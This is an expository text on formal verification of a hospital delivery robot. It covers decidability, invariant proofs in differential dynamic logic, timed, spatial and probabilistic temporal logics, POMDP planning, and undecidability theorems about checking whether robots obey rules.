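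Limiting the length of the run is another way to make the problem more realistic. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) shows that reachability within a fixed time is decidable for rectangular automata, even without initialisation, if no variable ever decreases. It is undecidable if variables can both increase and decrease, as a robot's distance from a wall does. A bounded time can still contain an unlimited number of mode changes if each interval between them is half the previous one, though a controller with a fixed 0.2 s cycle could not switch this way. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) shows that the decidable case is NEXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm for it needs exponential time in the worst case.

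Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke kept the model exact and relaxed the answer instead, in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (2012). The engineer writes the safety claim as a formula about real numbers. For example, it might state that for every starting gap between 4 m and 20 m and every walking speed up to 1.5 m/s, the robot touches nobody while moving during the next ten seconds. Each quantity must range over a bounded interval, and a computer must be able to calculate each function to any desired accuracy. This allows polynomials, sines and the solutions of well-behaved differential equations. The engineer also chooses a tolerance δ greater than zero. The algorithm then always stops with one of two answers:

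- The formula is true.
- A version of the formula that is stricter by δ is false.

If the robot is safe by less than δ, both answers are correct and the algorithm may return either. An answer of "true" is therefore an exact guarantee, but the other answer may be a false alarm. The engineer can investigate by choosing a smaller δ, which requires more computation.

The tool dReach, which Soonho Kong, Gao and colleagues published in 2015, applies this idea to hybrid automata with a limit on both the time and the number of mode changes. It suits a short manoeuvre better than a full eight-hour shift, because the delivery robot checks its gap 144,000 times in that shift and a formula that encoded each check separately would be enormous.

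### Proving that one robot is safe

Even when a problem is undecidable for a class of systems, it may be possible to prove the answer for one member of that class. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts, but a program that prints one line and stops clearly does. Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues gave procedures that can sometimes decide reachability for automata whose variables change at constant rates, although the general problem is undecidable. One procedure starts from the initial states and repeatedly adds every state the system can reach in one more step. It settles the question if it finds a bad state or if no new states appear, but it may run for ever. HyTech, a tool of this kind, verified a communication protocol used in Philips audio equipment.

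For the delivery robot, a short argument covers every run, however long. Its central idea is an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that nothing the robot or the person does can make false. Mitsch and colleagues use this one for passive safety:

if v > 0, then g > v²/2b + Vv/b

As before, b is the robot's braking rate and V the highest speed at which anyone moves. The right-hand side is the distance that the robot and an approaching person would cover between them if the robot braked now. At 1.5 m/s, it comes to 1.125 + 2.25 = 3.375 m. The proof has three parts:

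1. **The invariant is true at the start.** The robot sets off with a gap of more than 3.975 m.
2. **The invariant implies safety.** If the robot is moving, the right-hand side is positive, so the gap is positive and the robot is touching nobody.
3. **The invariant stays true in both modes.** In Drive, the robot and the person approach each other at no more than 3 m/s, so they close at most 0.6 m before the next check. A gap of more than 3.975 m therefore stays above 3.375 m. In Brake, the speed falls at rate b, so the term v²/2b shrinks at rate v and the term Vv/b shrinks at rate V. The required gap thus shrinks at rate v + V. The actual gap can shrink no faster than that, so it stays larger than the required one.

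The limit of 3.975 m is therefore 3.375 m for braking plus 0.6 m for the delay before it.

The argument does not require listing states or solving the equations of motion, and it holds however often the person changes direction. Mitsch and colleagues proved a version for any number of moving obstacles, each with its own top speed, whereas the grid model of the hospital became infeasible to check with just three pedestrians.

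Engineers can write such arguments in differential dynamic logic (dL) so that a computer can check them. André Platzer, a computer scientist, developed this logic for hybrid systems. A dL model is a short program that can contain differential equations as well as ordinary instructions. It can also contain choices that the model leaves open, such as "the person picks any speed up to V". Besides the form [α]S, familiar from the conditional that every off-line result takes, the logic has ⟨α⟩S, which means that S is true after at least one run of α. The three parts of the proof above correspond to a rule of the logic:

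from P → J, J → S and J → [α]J, conclude P → [α*]S

P describes the starting states and J is the invariant, so a proof about one round of deciding and moving covers any number of rounds.

Further rules reduce the differential equations to statements about their rates of change, as in the braking step. What remains is usually arithmetic with addition, multiplication and inequalities over the real numbers. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides all such statements, though it can be very slow with many variables. For a robot that drives in curves, Mitsch and colleagues treat its direction as a pair of variables with their own differential equations. This avoids describing the direction with sines and cosines, which would make the arithmetic undecidable.

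The difficult step is finding a J that is strong enough to imply safety but weak enough to stay true as the robot moves. No algorithm finds a suitable invariant for every safe system, so people had to supply much of the insight for the robots below.

### What the ground-robot proofs cover

Mitsch and colleagues proved their theorems in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for dL. Because the theorems use symbols rather than numbers, an engineer can substitute a particular robot's figures and calculate the effect of each imperfection. The table shows these effects for the delivery robot, with one assumption changed at a time.

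| Change to the assumptions | Gap required to keep driving |
|---|---|
| None | 3.975 m |
| The robot's position reading may be wrong by 0.1 m | 4.075 m |
| The robot's speed reading may be wrong by 0.1 m/s | 4.30 m |
| The robot may accelerate at 1 m/s² until the next check | 4.615 m |
| A wet floor may reduce braking to 80% | 4.82 m |
| The person also gets room to stop (reacts in 0.5 s, slows at 2 m/s²) | 5.29 m |

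The proofs also use some approximations that reduce performance. To simplify the arithmetic, Mitsch and colleagues measure the robot's distance from an obstacle along each of the two axes of the floor plan and use the larger figure. With a limit of 3.975 m, the robot may therefore have to brake for someone standing 5.6 m diagonally ahead.

A symbolic proof can reveal errors that trials with particular numbers miss. In *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, an interview with Muehlhauser, Platzer described a model of the European Train Control System whose designers had chosen the braking point from a few simulations. A slightly higher speed caused a collision. He also said that a collaborator had used KeYmaera to find two subtle flaws in the controllers of a robot for skull-base surgery, which its developers had already examined closely. One was a timing error caused by the system's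 inertia.

A robot that never moves satisfies every theorem about collisions, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that robots can reach their goals. One theorem covers a straight, empty lane in which the robot must stop inside a marked zone. If the zone at the pharmacy is 0.5 m long, the delivery robot has to approach it at less than about 0.82 m/s, or it might overshoot before its next check. If it approaches at 0.8 m/s, can accelerate at 1 m/s² and starts from rest 20 m from the zone, the theorem guarantees that it meets any deadline longer than 26.8 s.

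It is much harder to guarantee that a robot will reach its destination when people are around. If someone stepped in front of it each time it chose a new route, no controller could ensure that it arrived. For a robot that has to cross a moving obstacle's path, Mitsch and colleagues assume that the obstacle never slows below some minimum speed, so it cannot block the crossing forever. That assumption would not hold in a hospital, where a patient might stop to talk.

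In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) separated route-following from collision avoidance. Their robot follows arcs and straight lines between given points, and their model allows it to stray from the ideal path by a fixed tolerance. They proved that whenever the robot is within the tolerance of its target point, its speed is within the limits for that point. They also proved that at any time the robot can still reach its current target if it is moving and has not already driven past it. The robot avoids collisions only if its route planner supplies safe points and speed limits, and the theorems do not cover the planner.

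The safety proof took 279 interactions with a human user and 53,883 automatic steps. The proof that the robot can reach its target took 589 interactions and 225,607 automatic steps. Once complete, the proofs ran in 23 and 73 seconds respectively. Because the theorems hold for every choice of tolerance, reaction time and braking rate, engineers can reuse them for another robot that moves in the same way.

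### What AI-written proofs change

AI has greatly reduced the human work that large formal proofs require. In 2026, AI systems wrote very large computer-checked proofs in pure mathematics, though these proofs are only indirect evidence about robots.

Verifying a robot involves similar work, however, since someone has to propose an invariant, try to prove it and repair it when the proof fails. An AI system could take over much of this, including many of the 868 interactions that Bohrer and colleagues needed. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because the theorem prover rejects any step that does not follow. If proofs took less human effort, it would also be more practical to verify a robot again after each design change.

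Undecidability still applies, because an AI system is itself a program and Turing's argument covers all programs. In any fixed formal system, some safe automata also have no safety proof, however capable the prover. If every safe automaton in one of the undecidable classes had such a proof, an algorithm could go through all possible proofs in order while also searching for a run into a bad state. One search would eventually succeed, so the algorithm would decide reachability, which is impossible. This limit need not affect the delivery robot, whose proof takes three steps, and designers can choose controllers that are easy to prove safe.

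AI-written proofs also don't show whether the model matches the robot. Bohrer and colleagues tested their own model in a driving simulator with more detailed physics, using a monitor derived from their proof. The car's motion failed the monitor's test of the model between about 4% and 66% of the time, depending on the track and on who or what was driving. The car broke no safety requirement in these trials, but whenever its motion failed the test, the proof no longer guaranteed its safety.

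## What happens when a requirement speaks of time, space and probability?

Requirements for real robots usually contain numbers and places. For example, a drawer must open within five seconds of a nurse's request, the robot must keep clear of the area around a bed, and at least 95% of deliveries must succeed. Logicians have extended temporal logic to cover all of these. Some extensions add little to the computation needed for verification, while others make verification undecidable, sometimes for only one of the two questions an engineer might ask about a requirement.

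### Could any robot do this, and does this one?

Satisfiability is the question of whether any system at all could meet a given requirement. Model checking asks whether one particular system does.

Suppose the hospital has two rules for the delivery robot. It must collect samples from ward 3 at least once every ten minutes, and after each collection it must spend fifteen minutes disinfecting its drawer before collecting again. No robot can obey both rules. An engineer who relies on model checking will see one design after another fail, and may never suspect that the rules are at fault. A satisfiability test checks the rules without needing a design, so it can reveal the contradiction before design work begins.

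The same test shows whether one requirement implies another. A formula is valid if every system satisfies it, which is true exactly when no system satisfies its negation. If "A implies B" is valid and a supplier has proved that its robot meets A, the hospital knows, without seeing the software, that the robot also meets B.

For LTL, satisfiability and model checking are both PSPACE-complete, and a model checker can answer either question. To test satisfiability, the engineer builds a model that allows every possible run and checks it against the negation of the requirement. Any counterexample is a run that meets the requirement. This method works only if the logic can express the negation and a single model can contain all behaviours. If either condition fails, satisfiability can be undecidable even though model checking takes little computation.

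If a robot passes a model check, its requirement must be satisfiable. Undecidable satisfiability is therefore mainly a problem for designers who have not yet found a working design, because they cannot always find out whether one exists.

### Exact and approximate deadlines

Metric Temporal Logic (MTL) attaches time intervals to the temporal operators. For example,

□(press → ◇₌₅ open)

means that whenever a nurse presses the button, the drawer opens exactly five seconds later. Ouaknine and Worrell (2008), in *Some Recent Results in Metric Temporal Logic*, explain why exact times make satisfiability undecidable when time is continuous. With them, a requirement can describe a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape:

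1. The events of the first second spell out the symbols on the starting tape. Because time is continuous, one second has room for any number of events.
2. The events of each later second spell out the tape after one more step of the machine.
3. A symbol that the machine leaves alone must occur again exactly one second later, which copies it to the next version of the tape. Other rules describe the symbols that the machine changes.
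4. The machine must eventually halt.

Some behaviour meets all these conditions exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm for satisfiability would solve the halting problem.

*The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality* (Alur, Feder and Henzinger, 1996) avoids this by forbidding exact times. A formula in its Metric Interval Temporal Logic (MITL) can require the drawer to open between 4.9 and 5.1 seconds after the press, or within any other interval longer than zero. A copied symbol can now arrive slightly early or late, so symbols that are close together may change places and the tape becomes unreliable. Satisfiability and model checking for MITL are both EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case they need memory exponential in the length of the formula. The proof assumes that only finitely many changes happen in any finite period, as is true of any physical robot.

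Another solution is to keep the exact deadline but measure it with a digital clock. As Alur and colleagues note, "exactly 5 ticks" then covers real delays from just over 4 ticks to just under 6. If the clock ticks every 0.2 s, a deadline of 25 ticks allows any delay between 4.8 and 5.2 s.

The table shows results that Ouaknine and Worrell collected for continuous time, with a timed automaton as the robot's model. Each entry is the complexity class for which the problem is complete.

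| Times that the logic allows | Example | Does this robot meet it? | Could any robot meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LTL) | The drawer eventually opens | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Earliest or latest times | The drawer opens within 5 s | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Any interval longer than zero (MITL) | The drawer opens after 4 to 5 s | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Exact times, with restrictions (coflat MTL) | After every press, the drawer opens exactly 5 s later | EXPSPACE | Undecidable |
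| Exact times anywhere (MTL) | From some point on, another signal follows each signal exactly 1 s later | Undecidable | Undecidable |

In the coflat row, the two questions have different answers. To refute the drawer requirement, a model checker need only find one press and examine the five seconds after it. A run that satisfies the requirement must get the timing right after every press, forever, which allows such requirements to describe an endless computation. The negation of a coflat formula need not be coflat, so engineers cannot use the LTL trick to turn the model checker into a satisfiability test.

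The results also change if a requirement refers only to the moments at which events occur, as in a log. The copying rule then ensures that every symbol has a copy, but it does not stop extra symbols from appearing. Ouaknine and Worrell's *On the Decidability and Complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over Finite Words* (2007) proves that both questions are decidable for finite logs, but the worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Their earlier paper, *On Metric Temporal Logic and Faulty Turing Machines* (2006), proves that both are undecidable for infinite logs.

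The theory of MITL took more than two decades to produce a practical tool, which appeared in 2017. In *MightyPPL*, Ho, Krishna and colleagues (2026) presented the first practical tool that can also model check requirements with exact deadlines, like the one for the drawer. They tested it on a lamp that blinks when someone presses its button and then three more times at exact intervals. The tool checked each of ten requirements in under 0.4 s.

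The lamp is a toy example, and checking satisfiability can take much longer even without exact times. The same tool took 565 s to check one short MITL-style formula about three kinds of event in one configuration, and exceeded the 600 s limit in another.

### Areas that move

*Combining Spatial and Temporal Logics* (Gabelaia, Kontchakov and colleagues, 2005) studies satisfiability for requirements about moving areas. The simplest spatial language in the paper, RCC-8, has eight relations between two regions, such as being disconnected, touching only at their edges or partly overlapping. A region must have area throughout, so it cannot include loose points or lines. The most expressive language, S4ᵤ, allows any set of points and can refer to a set's interior and its closure (the set together with its edge).

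The simplest way to add time is to apply LTL's operators to whole statements about space, as in "the robot's area stays disconnected from the bed's area until a nurse moves the bed". Satisfiability is then PSPACE-complete, even with S4ᵤ. An algorithm can treat each spatial statement as a single true-or-false symbol and use the LTL method to propose which symbols are true at each moment. It then checks separately for each moment whether a suitable layout exists.

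This language cannot compare where something is now with where it will be later. Gabelaia and colleagues therefore added an operator ○, where ○X is the area that X will occupy at the next moment. The moments now depend on each other, and the computational complexity rises sharply as the spatial language becomes more expressive. Their summary table includes the following results, again with the complexity class for which each problem is complete.

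| What the spatial language can describe | Space alone | Time applied to statements only | Areas compared with the next moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight relations between two regions (RCC-8) | NP | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| The same for unions, intersections and complements of regions (BRCC-8) | NP | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| How any number of regions and their interiors meet (RC) | NP | PSPACE | 2EXPSPACE |
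| Any set of points, with interiors and closures (S4ᵤ) | PSPACE | PSPACE | Undecidable |

2EXPSPACE problems can need memory that grows as an exponential of an exponential. Much of the increase comes from allowing claims about every point at once. With unions, for instance, a hospital could require every point of a ward to be in the disinfected area now or at the next moment. Each point then has its own history, and a layout that satisfies the requirement may need a great many different histories.

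Gabelaia and colleagues used Post's correspondence problem to prove that satisfiability is undecidable for S4ᵤ with ○. The problem is to decide whether a given set of tiles, each with one word at the top and another at the bottom, can form a row in which the top and bottom spell the same text. No algorithm can do this for every set of tiles, but a satisfiability test for S4ᵤ with ○ would provide one. Satisfiability remains undecidable when the requirement is limited to a finite period, because the formula does not fix the period's length.

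Two requirements for the delivery robot illustrate the difference:

- **Decidable language:** "The area that the robot will occupy at the next moment never touches the area that a person occupies now." RCC-8 can express this as □DC(○Robot, Person), where DC means "disconnected".
- **Undecidable language:** "Every point of the path that the robot plans at the next moment lies on the path that it plans now, or at an end of it." The robot may thus shorten its path but not change it. A path is a line without width, so this requirement needs S4ᵤ.

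The path requirement is written in an undecidable language, but it is easy to satisfy, since any robot that never changes its plan satisfies it. The designer can also replace the line with a strip as wide as the robot. A strip is a region, so RCC-8 can express the new version, and satisfiability is again in PSPACE.

Model checking a particular robot avoids the problem if its map is finite. On the hospital's 100 × 100 grid, the path requirement becomes 10,000 LTL formulas, one for each square: if the square is on the path at the next moment, it is on the path now. An ordinary model checker can handle these if the robot's state space is small enough.

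### Requirements with probabilities

Hospitals cannot expect every delivery to succeed, but they can require a success rate. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces the "on every path" and "on some path" of CTL with a probability. For example,

P≥0.95(F delivered)

means that the robot eventually delivers with probability at least 0.95. PCTL formulas can combine and nest such statements, and they can limit the number of steps, as in "within ten steps". They describe Markov chains, which are models that give the probability of moving from each state to each possible next state.

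Suppose the robot is waiting for a lift. Each minute it gets in with probability 0.6, keeps waiting with probability 0.3, and gives up with probability 0.1. If x is the probability that it eventually gets in, then

x = 0.6 + 0.3x

so x is 6/7, or about 0.857. A requirement of 0.85 passes and one of 0.95 fails. The answer depends on the three figures being right, and a robot may need to update them on board.

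For a larger chain, the model checker solves one linear equation per state, and it handles nested formulas from the inside out, as CTL checkers do. This takes polynomial time. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with chains of more than 10¹⁰ states. State-space explosion still limits the method.

Satisfiability is far harder. Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, proved that the problem, which had been open for 30 years, is highly undecidable. With the ordinary halting problem, you can at least confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but no procedure can recognize every satisfiable PCTL formula or every unsatisfiable one.

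It follows that PCTL has no sound and complete proof system, meaning a set of axioms and rules that proves every valid formula and nothing else. If one existed, a search through its proofs would eventually confirm any valid formula. First-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, is also undecidable but has such a system. Any sound proof system for PCTL leaves some true implications between requirements unproved.

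### How two probabilities can hold a number

The proof shows that PCTL formulas can describe two-counter machines. A formula has a fixed length, so it cannot list every value a counter might take. Chodil and Kučera instead store the value in a pair of probabilities. Their earlier paper, *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024), gives explicit formulas for adding and subtracting one. With one choice of constants, the first few values are as follows.

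| Count | Probability that the next state has label a | Probability that the next state has label b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.05625 |

To subtract one from the count, the requirement sets a probability of 13/16, or 0.8125, that either the next state lacks label a or the next two states both have it. From a state with count 1, the next state lacks label a with probability 0.625 and has it with probability 0.375. The remaining 0.1875 must come from the second case, so a next state with label a must lead to another a with probability 0.1875/0.375 = 0.5, which represents count 0. The same condition reduces count 2 to count 1, and so on. A similar condition controls the probability of label b.

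When there are several possible next states, these conditions fix only the average of their probabilities, so one state's could be too high and another's too low. Chodil and Kučera prevent this by choosing pairs that, as points in a plane, are the corners of a convex shape. A corner cannot be an average of other points in the shape, and a further condition stops any state's pair from lying outside it. Single probabilities would not work, because they lie on a line segment, which has only two corners.

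This construction depends on exact probabilities, much as the MTL proof depends on exact times. Banning the equals sign would not rule out exact probabilities, because "at least 13/16" and "at most 13/16" together mean "exactly 13/16".

Some satisfiable PCTL requirements can also be satisfied only by models with infinitely many states. One example is "with some positive probability the robot never collides, although a collision always remains possible". In a finite chain, a risk that never disappears cannot become arbitrarily small, so a collision eventually happens with probability 1. In an infinite chain, the risk can shrink quickly enough to leave a positive probability that the robot never collides.

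Real robots are finite, but Chodil and Kučera proved that satisfiability is undecidable for finite systems too. A tool can use Tarski's algorithm for real arithmetic to test whether any chain with one state satisfies a formula, then any with two states, and so on. It will find a finite chain that satisfies the formula if there is one, but otherwise it may run for ever.

Several restricted versions are decidable. In qualitative PCTL, the only thresholds are 0 and 1, so a requirement can only make an event possible, impossible or certain (in the sense of having probability 1). Satisfiability is then EXPTIME-complete, so deciding it takes exponential time in the worst case. For requirements in which every part depends on a bounded number of steps, researchers have found an upper limit on the size of the chains that a tool must consider. A tool can therefore find contradictions among rules such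 as "The robot delivers within ten steps with probability at least 0.95".

### Planning with sensors that cannot tell two places apart

The robot at the lift had no choices to make. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the robot chooses among the actions available in each state, and each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. A strategy determines which action the robot takes. If the robot always knows its exact state, a computer can find in polynomial time the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal.

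In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), several states can produce the same sensor reading. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) gives the example of a robot on a small grid that cannot distinguish two squares. If the robot always takes the same action when it gets that reading, it has no chance of reaching its goal while avoiding a hazard. If it remembers what it has done, it can succeed by going east twice and then south.

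The delivery robot could face a similar problem at two junctions, A and B, that look the same. It starts at A and has to turn at B to reach the pharmacy. Turning at A leads into an isolation ward that it must never enter. Each time it tries to drive from A to B, it succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise its wheels slip and it stays at A. A barrier stops it from going past B. If it drives on twice and then turns, it reaches the pharmacy with probability 1 − 0.2² = 96%, and if it drives on three times first, the probability is 99.2%. Every further attempt improves the odds, so there is no best strategy.

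After n attempts, the robot is still at A with probability 0.2ⁿ. The robot's belief consists of the probabilities of being in each state, and a good strategy depends on this belief. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, and they can store a count much as the clock reading of 2⁻ⁿ did in the trip-meter example.

If the sensors reveal nothing, a strategy is a fixed sequence of actions, and each action multiplies the belief by a matrix of probabilities. Even in this case, no algorithm can always tell whether some sequence reaches the goal with probability above one half. Approximation is no easier in general. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) notes that it is undecidable whether the best achievable probability is above 2/3 or below 1/3. An algorithm can decide, however, whether some strategy reaches the goal with probability exactly 1.

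All these negative results concern planning without a time limit. Engineers can change the problem in several ways:

- **Limit the number of steps.** A robot that gets one of three readings at each of 20 steps can see about 3.5 billion sequences of readings. This is a finite number, so an optimal plan exists and a computer can find it in principle.
- **Discount the future.** If each step counts for 5% less than the one before, everything after step 200 makes up less than 0.004% of the total. A computer can therefore approximate the best total to any accuracy. But a collision late in the shift then hardly counts, which makes discounting a poor fit for safety.
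- **Limit the memory.** A designer can search only for strategies that remember, say, a count of up to three. The robot and its strategy together form a finite Markov chain, which a PCTL model checker can verify. The result is a real guarantee for that robot, but does not show how much better a robot with more memory could do.
- **Calculate bounds.** Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe methods that examine a finite selection of beliefs and return a lower and an upper limit on the best probability. A finer selection can narrow the gap, but no method can guarantee to make it as small as the engineer wants in every case.

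Better sensors can also help. In a revealing POMDP, the sensors have some chance of identifying the exact state after each step. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) reports that questions about reaching a goal are decidable for this class. The hospital could put a sign at junction B that the robot reads one time in ten. If the robot keeps driving until it reads the sign, it eventually turns at the right junction with probability 1, and this strategy is optimal.

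A finished robot's software already fixes its strategy, so a hospital that buys one does not have to solve the planning problem. The robot's memory is also finite, so the robot and its modelled surroundings form a finite chain, but that chain may still be too large to check. If the software stores its belief as ten 32-bit numbers, the memory alone has 2³²⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁶) possible states.

### Choosing what to express

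More expressive logics can make even model checking undecidable. *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026) proves this for a logic whose requirements can compare several runs of a Markov chain. The proof uses the problem of finding a fixed sequence of actions that succeeds with probability above one half. By contrast, *Possibilistic Computation Tree Logic over Finitely-Valued Kripke Structures* (2025) replaces probabilities with a finite scale of degrees of possibility. Satisfiability is then decidable, and the logic has a complete proof system.

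Whether a restriction is acceptable depends on what the hospital needs to know. A nurse will not notice if the drawer opens 0.1 s late, and a strip describes a robot's path better than a line does. Probabilities are harder to give up. Qualitative PCTL can express that a collision is possible, but a certifier needs to know whether there will be fewer than one collision in a million hours.

Designers can use different logics for different questions. They can keep the precise requirement for model checking and test a weaker version for contradictions, for example by replacing "exactly 5 s" with "between 4.9 and 5.1 s" or "at least 95%" with "more than 0%". Anything that meets the precise requirement also meets the weaker one, so if the weaker one is contradictory, the precise one must be too. But the precise requirement may be impossible even when the weaker one is satisfiable, and designers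 may only be able to confirm that it can be met by building a model that passes.

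## Could a general checker tell whether any robot will obey a given rule?

A hospital that buys robots from several suppliers might want one tool that can check, from any robot's program, whether the robot will always obey a given rule. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, proved that for a wide range of rules no algorithm can do this for every robot, if robots can use unlimited memory. Their proof adapts Rice's theorem, a classic result about ordinary software. Other writers have drawn much broader conclusions about AI from similar arguments, but not all of these conclusions follow.

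### Rice's theorem

In 1953, H. G. Rice published a proof that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, so two programs that give the same output for every input either both have it or both lack it. Outputting 7 when the input is 3 is a semantic property, but having fewer than a thousand lines is not, because a programmer can add useless lines without changing any output. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

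The proof shows that a checker for any such property would solve the halting problem, which Turing had proved impossible. Take a program that runs for ever on every input, and suppose that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works with "has" and "lacks" exchanged.) Some other program, G, has the property. To find out whether a program M halts on an input x, write a new program with two instructions:

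1. Run M on x.
2. When M has finished, do whatever G would do.

If M halts, the new program gives the same outputs as G, so it has the property. If M never halts, the new program never gets past its first instruction, so it lacks the property. Anyone with the checker could therefore find out whether M halts.

This construction does not produce a working robot, because the delivery robot has to respond to its sensors every 0.2 s and a program stuck on its first instruction would never respond. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also point out that robot programs interact with their surroundings and may never end, and that engineers usually cannot join two of them together. Rice's theorem therefore does not apply directly to robots.

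### Robots as streams of interactions

In Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's model, a robot repeats one cycle for ever. In each cycle it reads a situation s from its sensors and produces a behaviour b, both from finite lists, and it may execute only a fixed maximum number of instructions. The pair (s, b) is one interaction, and a run of the robot is an infinite stream of them:

(s₀, b₀)(s₁, b₁)(s₂, b₂)…

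One possible behaviour, nil, means the robot idles. A rule P divides all streams into those that obey it and those that break it. A robot satisfies P if every stream it can produce obeys P, and P is non-trivial if some robots satisfy it and others do not.

The theorem covers rules that are also regular, which means that they meet two conditions:

- **Idling first is no excuse.** If a stream breaks the rule, it still does so after any finite period of idling is added at the beginning.
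- **Earlier activity does not excuse permanent idling.** If a stream in which the robot only idles breaks the rule, it still does so after any finite period of activity is added at the beginning.

Some rules for the delivery robot are regular and others are not.

| Rule | Does a robot that always idles obey it? | Is the rule regular? |
|---|---|---|
| Never touch anyone while moving | Yes | Yes |
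| Eventually answer every call | No | Yes |
| Stay still for the first minute after start-up | Yes | No: a minute of idling turns a bad stream into a good one |
| Reach the pharmacy within ten minutes of start-up | No | No: a robot that arrives in five minutes may idle afterwards |

The last two rules concern only a fixed number of cycles. The two conditions together exclude every non-trivial rule of this kind, and the theorem is about robots that must obey a rule indefinitely. Rules about a fixed number of cycles are decidable in principle. An eight-hour shift has a fixed number of cycles, and the sensors have finitely many possible readings, so the robot has finitely many possible runs in one shift. Given enough time, a checker that knew which readings could occur could examine every run.

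### A computation in the background

To repair Rice's construction, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen let the robot work on the halting problem in the background, a few instructions per cycle, while it continues to respond on time. All robots that only idle behave identically, so either all of them obey the rule or none does. The proof treats these two cases separately:

1. **Idle robots obey the rule**, as with "never touch anyone while moving". Take some robot that breaks the rule. The new robot idles while it runs M on x in the background. If M halts, the new robot starts to behave like the rule-breaking one.
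2. **Idle robots break the rule**, as with "eventually answer every call". Take some robot that obeys the rule. The new robot behaves like it while it runs M on x in the background. If M halts, the new robot idles for ever.

In both cases the new robot breaks the rule exactly when M halts. Under the regularity conditions, its good behaviour before the switch cannot make up for what happens afterwards. A checker that worked for every robot would therefore solve the halting problem.

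Wiedermann and van Leeuwen add that no procedure can even list all the robots that satisfy the rule. Therefore, in any sound formal system, some obedient robots cannot be proved obedient, as with the undecidable classes of automata discussed earlier.

The background computation may need any amount of memory. The theorem therefore assumes that the robots either have universal processors, which can run any program and never run out of memory, or can off-load the computation to an outside machine that reports back when M halts. Real robots have finite memory, so the background computation must eventually halt, run out of memory or loop by returning to an earlier state, and a large enough computer could work out which. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen note that the question is decidable if finite automata can describe both the robot's streams and the rule. For a real robot working alone, the obstacle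 is therefore state-space explosion rather than undecidability.

### Checkers that also test the robot

A checker might do better if it could also watch the robot. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's second theorem concerns a verifier that has the robot's complete program and tests the robot in situations the verifier chooses, one at a time. After a finite time, the verifier must stop and answer "yes" (the robot will always obey the rule) or "no". The theorem applies even if the verifier is not an algorithm and has some unexplained ability to give the right answer.

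The proof is a diagonal argument, which constructs something that does the opposite of whatever a supposed method predicts about it. The robot in the proof obeys the rule until it learns the checker's verdict on whether it will always obey. It then breaks the rule if the verdict is "yes" and keeps obeying forever if the verdict is "no", so the verdict is wrong in both cases. The robot does not need a universal processor, because it only has to wait for the verdict and react to it.

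This argument depends on the robot having access to the verifier's progress. A hospital could withhold the verdict, although a robot delivering medicines could infer that it had passed. A better defence is to treat the verdict as another input that could take either value, much as the agent checker described earlier tried every combination of sensor signals. "No" is then the correct verdict, because the robot in the proof would break the rule after receiving "yes". But Wiedermann and van Leeuwen count only streams that can occur. If the verifier always answers "no", this robot never receives a "yes", so it satisfies the rule by their definition.

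They also require that the verdict not depend on which test the verifier chose. They call this requirement quite strong, but any verifier that is always right meets it, since whether a robot satisfies the rule does not depend on the test. Ordinary testers do not meet it, because they might find a fault with one test and miss it with another. The theorem does not imply that such testers are useless.

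### Robots with limited memory

An earlier report by the same two researchers, *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (2021), deals with robots that have bounded memory. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann consider an observer who watches one robot send an instruction to another. The observer has a module that receives the robots' programs and the relevant data and must decide whether the instruction obeys a rule. They call the module feasible if its time and memory stay within limits set by the size of its inputs, so that a robot could run it too.

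Suppose two delivery robots meet at a doorway while a patient is crossing. One can tell the other to wait, which obeys the safety rule, or to go, which breaks it. A designer could program a robot to do the following:

1. Read the other robot's program.
2. Ask the module whether a robot with that program, in the sender's place, would send an instruction that obeys the rule.
3. If the answer is yes, send "go". If it is no, send "wait".

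When two copies of this robot meet, the question in step 2 is about the sender's own instruction, and the sender then makes the answer false. So no feasible module can be right about every pair of robots. The proof does not use the halting problem, so it also applies to modules that are not algorithms.

For most robots, an observer can easily predict the instruction by running the sender's program for one cycle on the same data. With the robot above, this simulation would call the module, which would start another simulation, and so on without end. The theorem thus rules out an infallible module small enough to run on the robots it judges. An observer can avoid the contradiction by using a module that needs a more powerful computer than any of the robots has and not letting the robots consult it.

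### Do the theorems rule out ethical governors?

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", components meant to keep a robot from acting unethically while it operates. They cite Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who proposed such a governor for military robots. They draw a similar conclusion from their result about the module.

In both theorems, the checker has to predict from a robot's program either whether the robot will obey for ever or what it is about to do. A governor can have a much easier task. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey, describes constraint methods that test whether a proposed action would satisfy a given set of constraints. A governor of this kind tests an action the robot has already chosen and blocks it if it fails, so it does not need to read the robot's program or predict its later actions.

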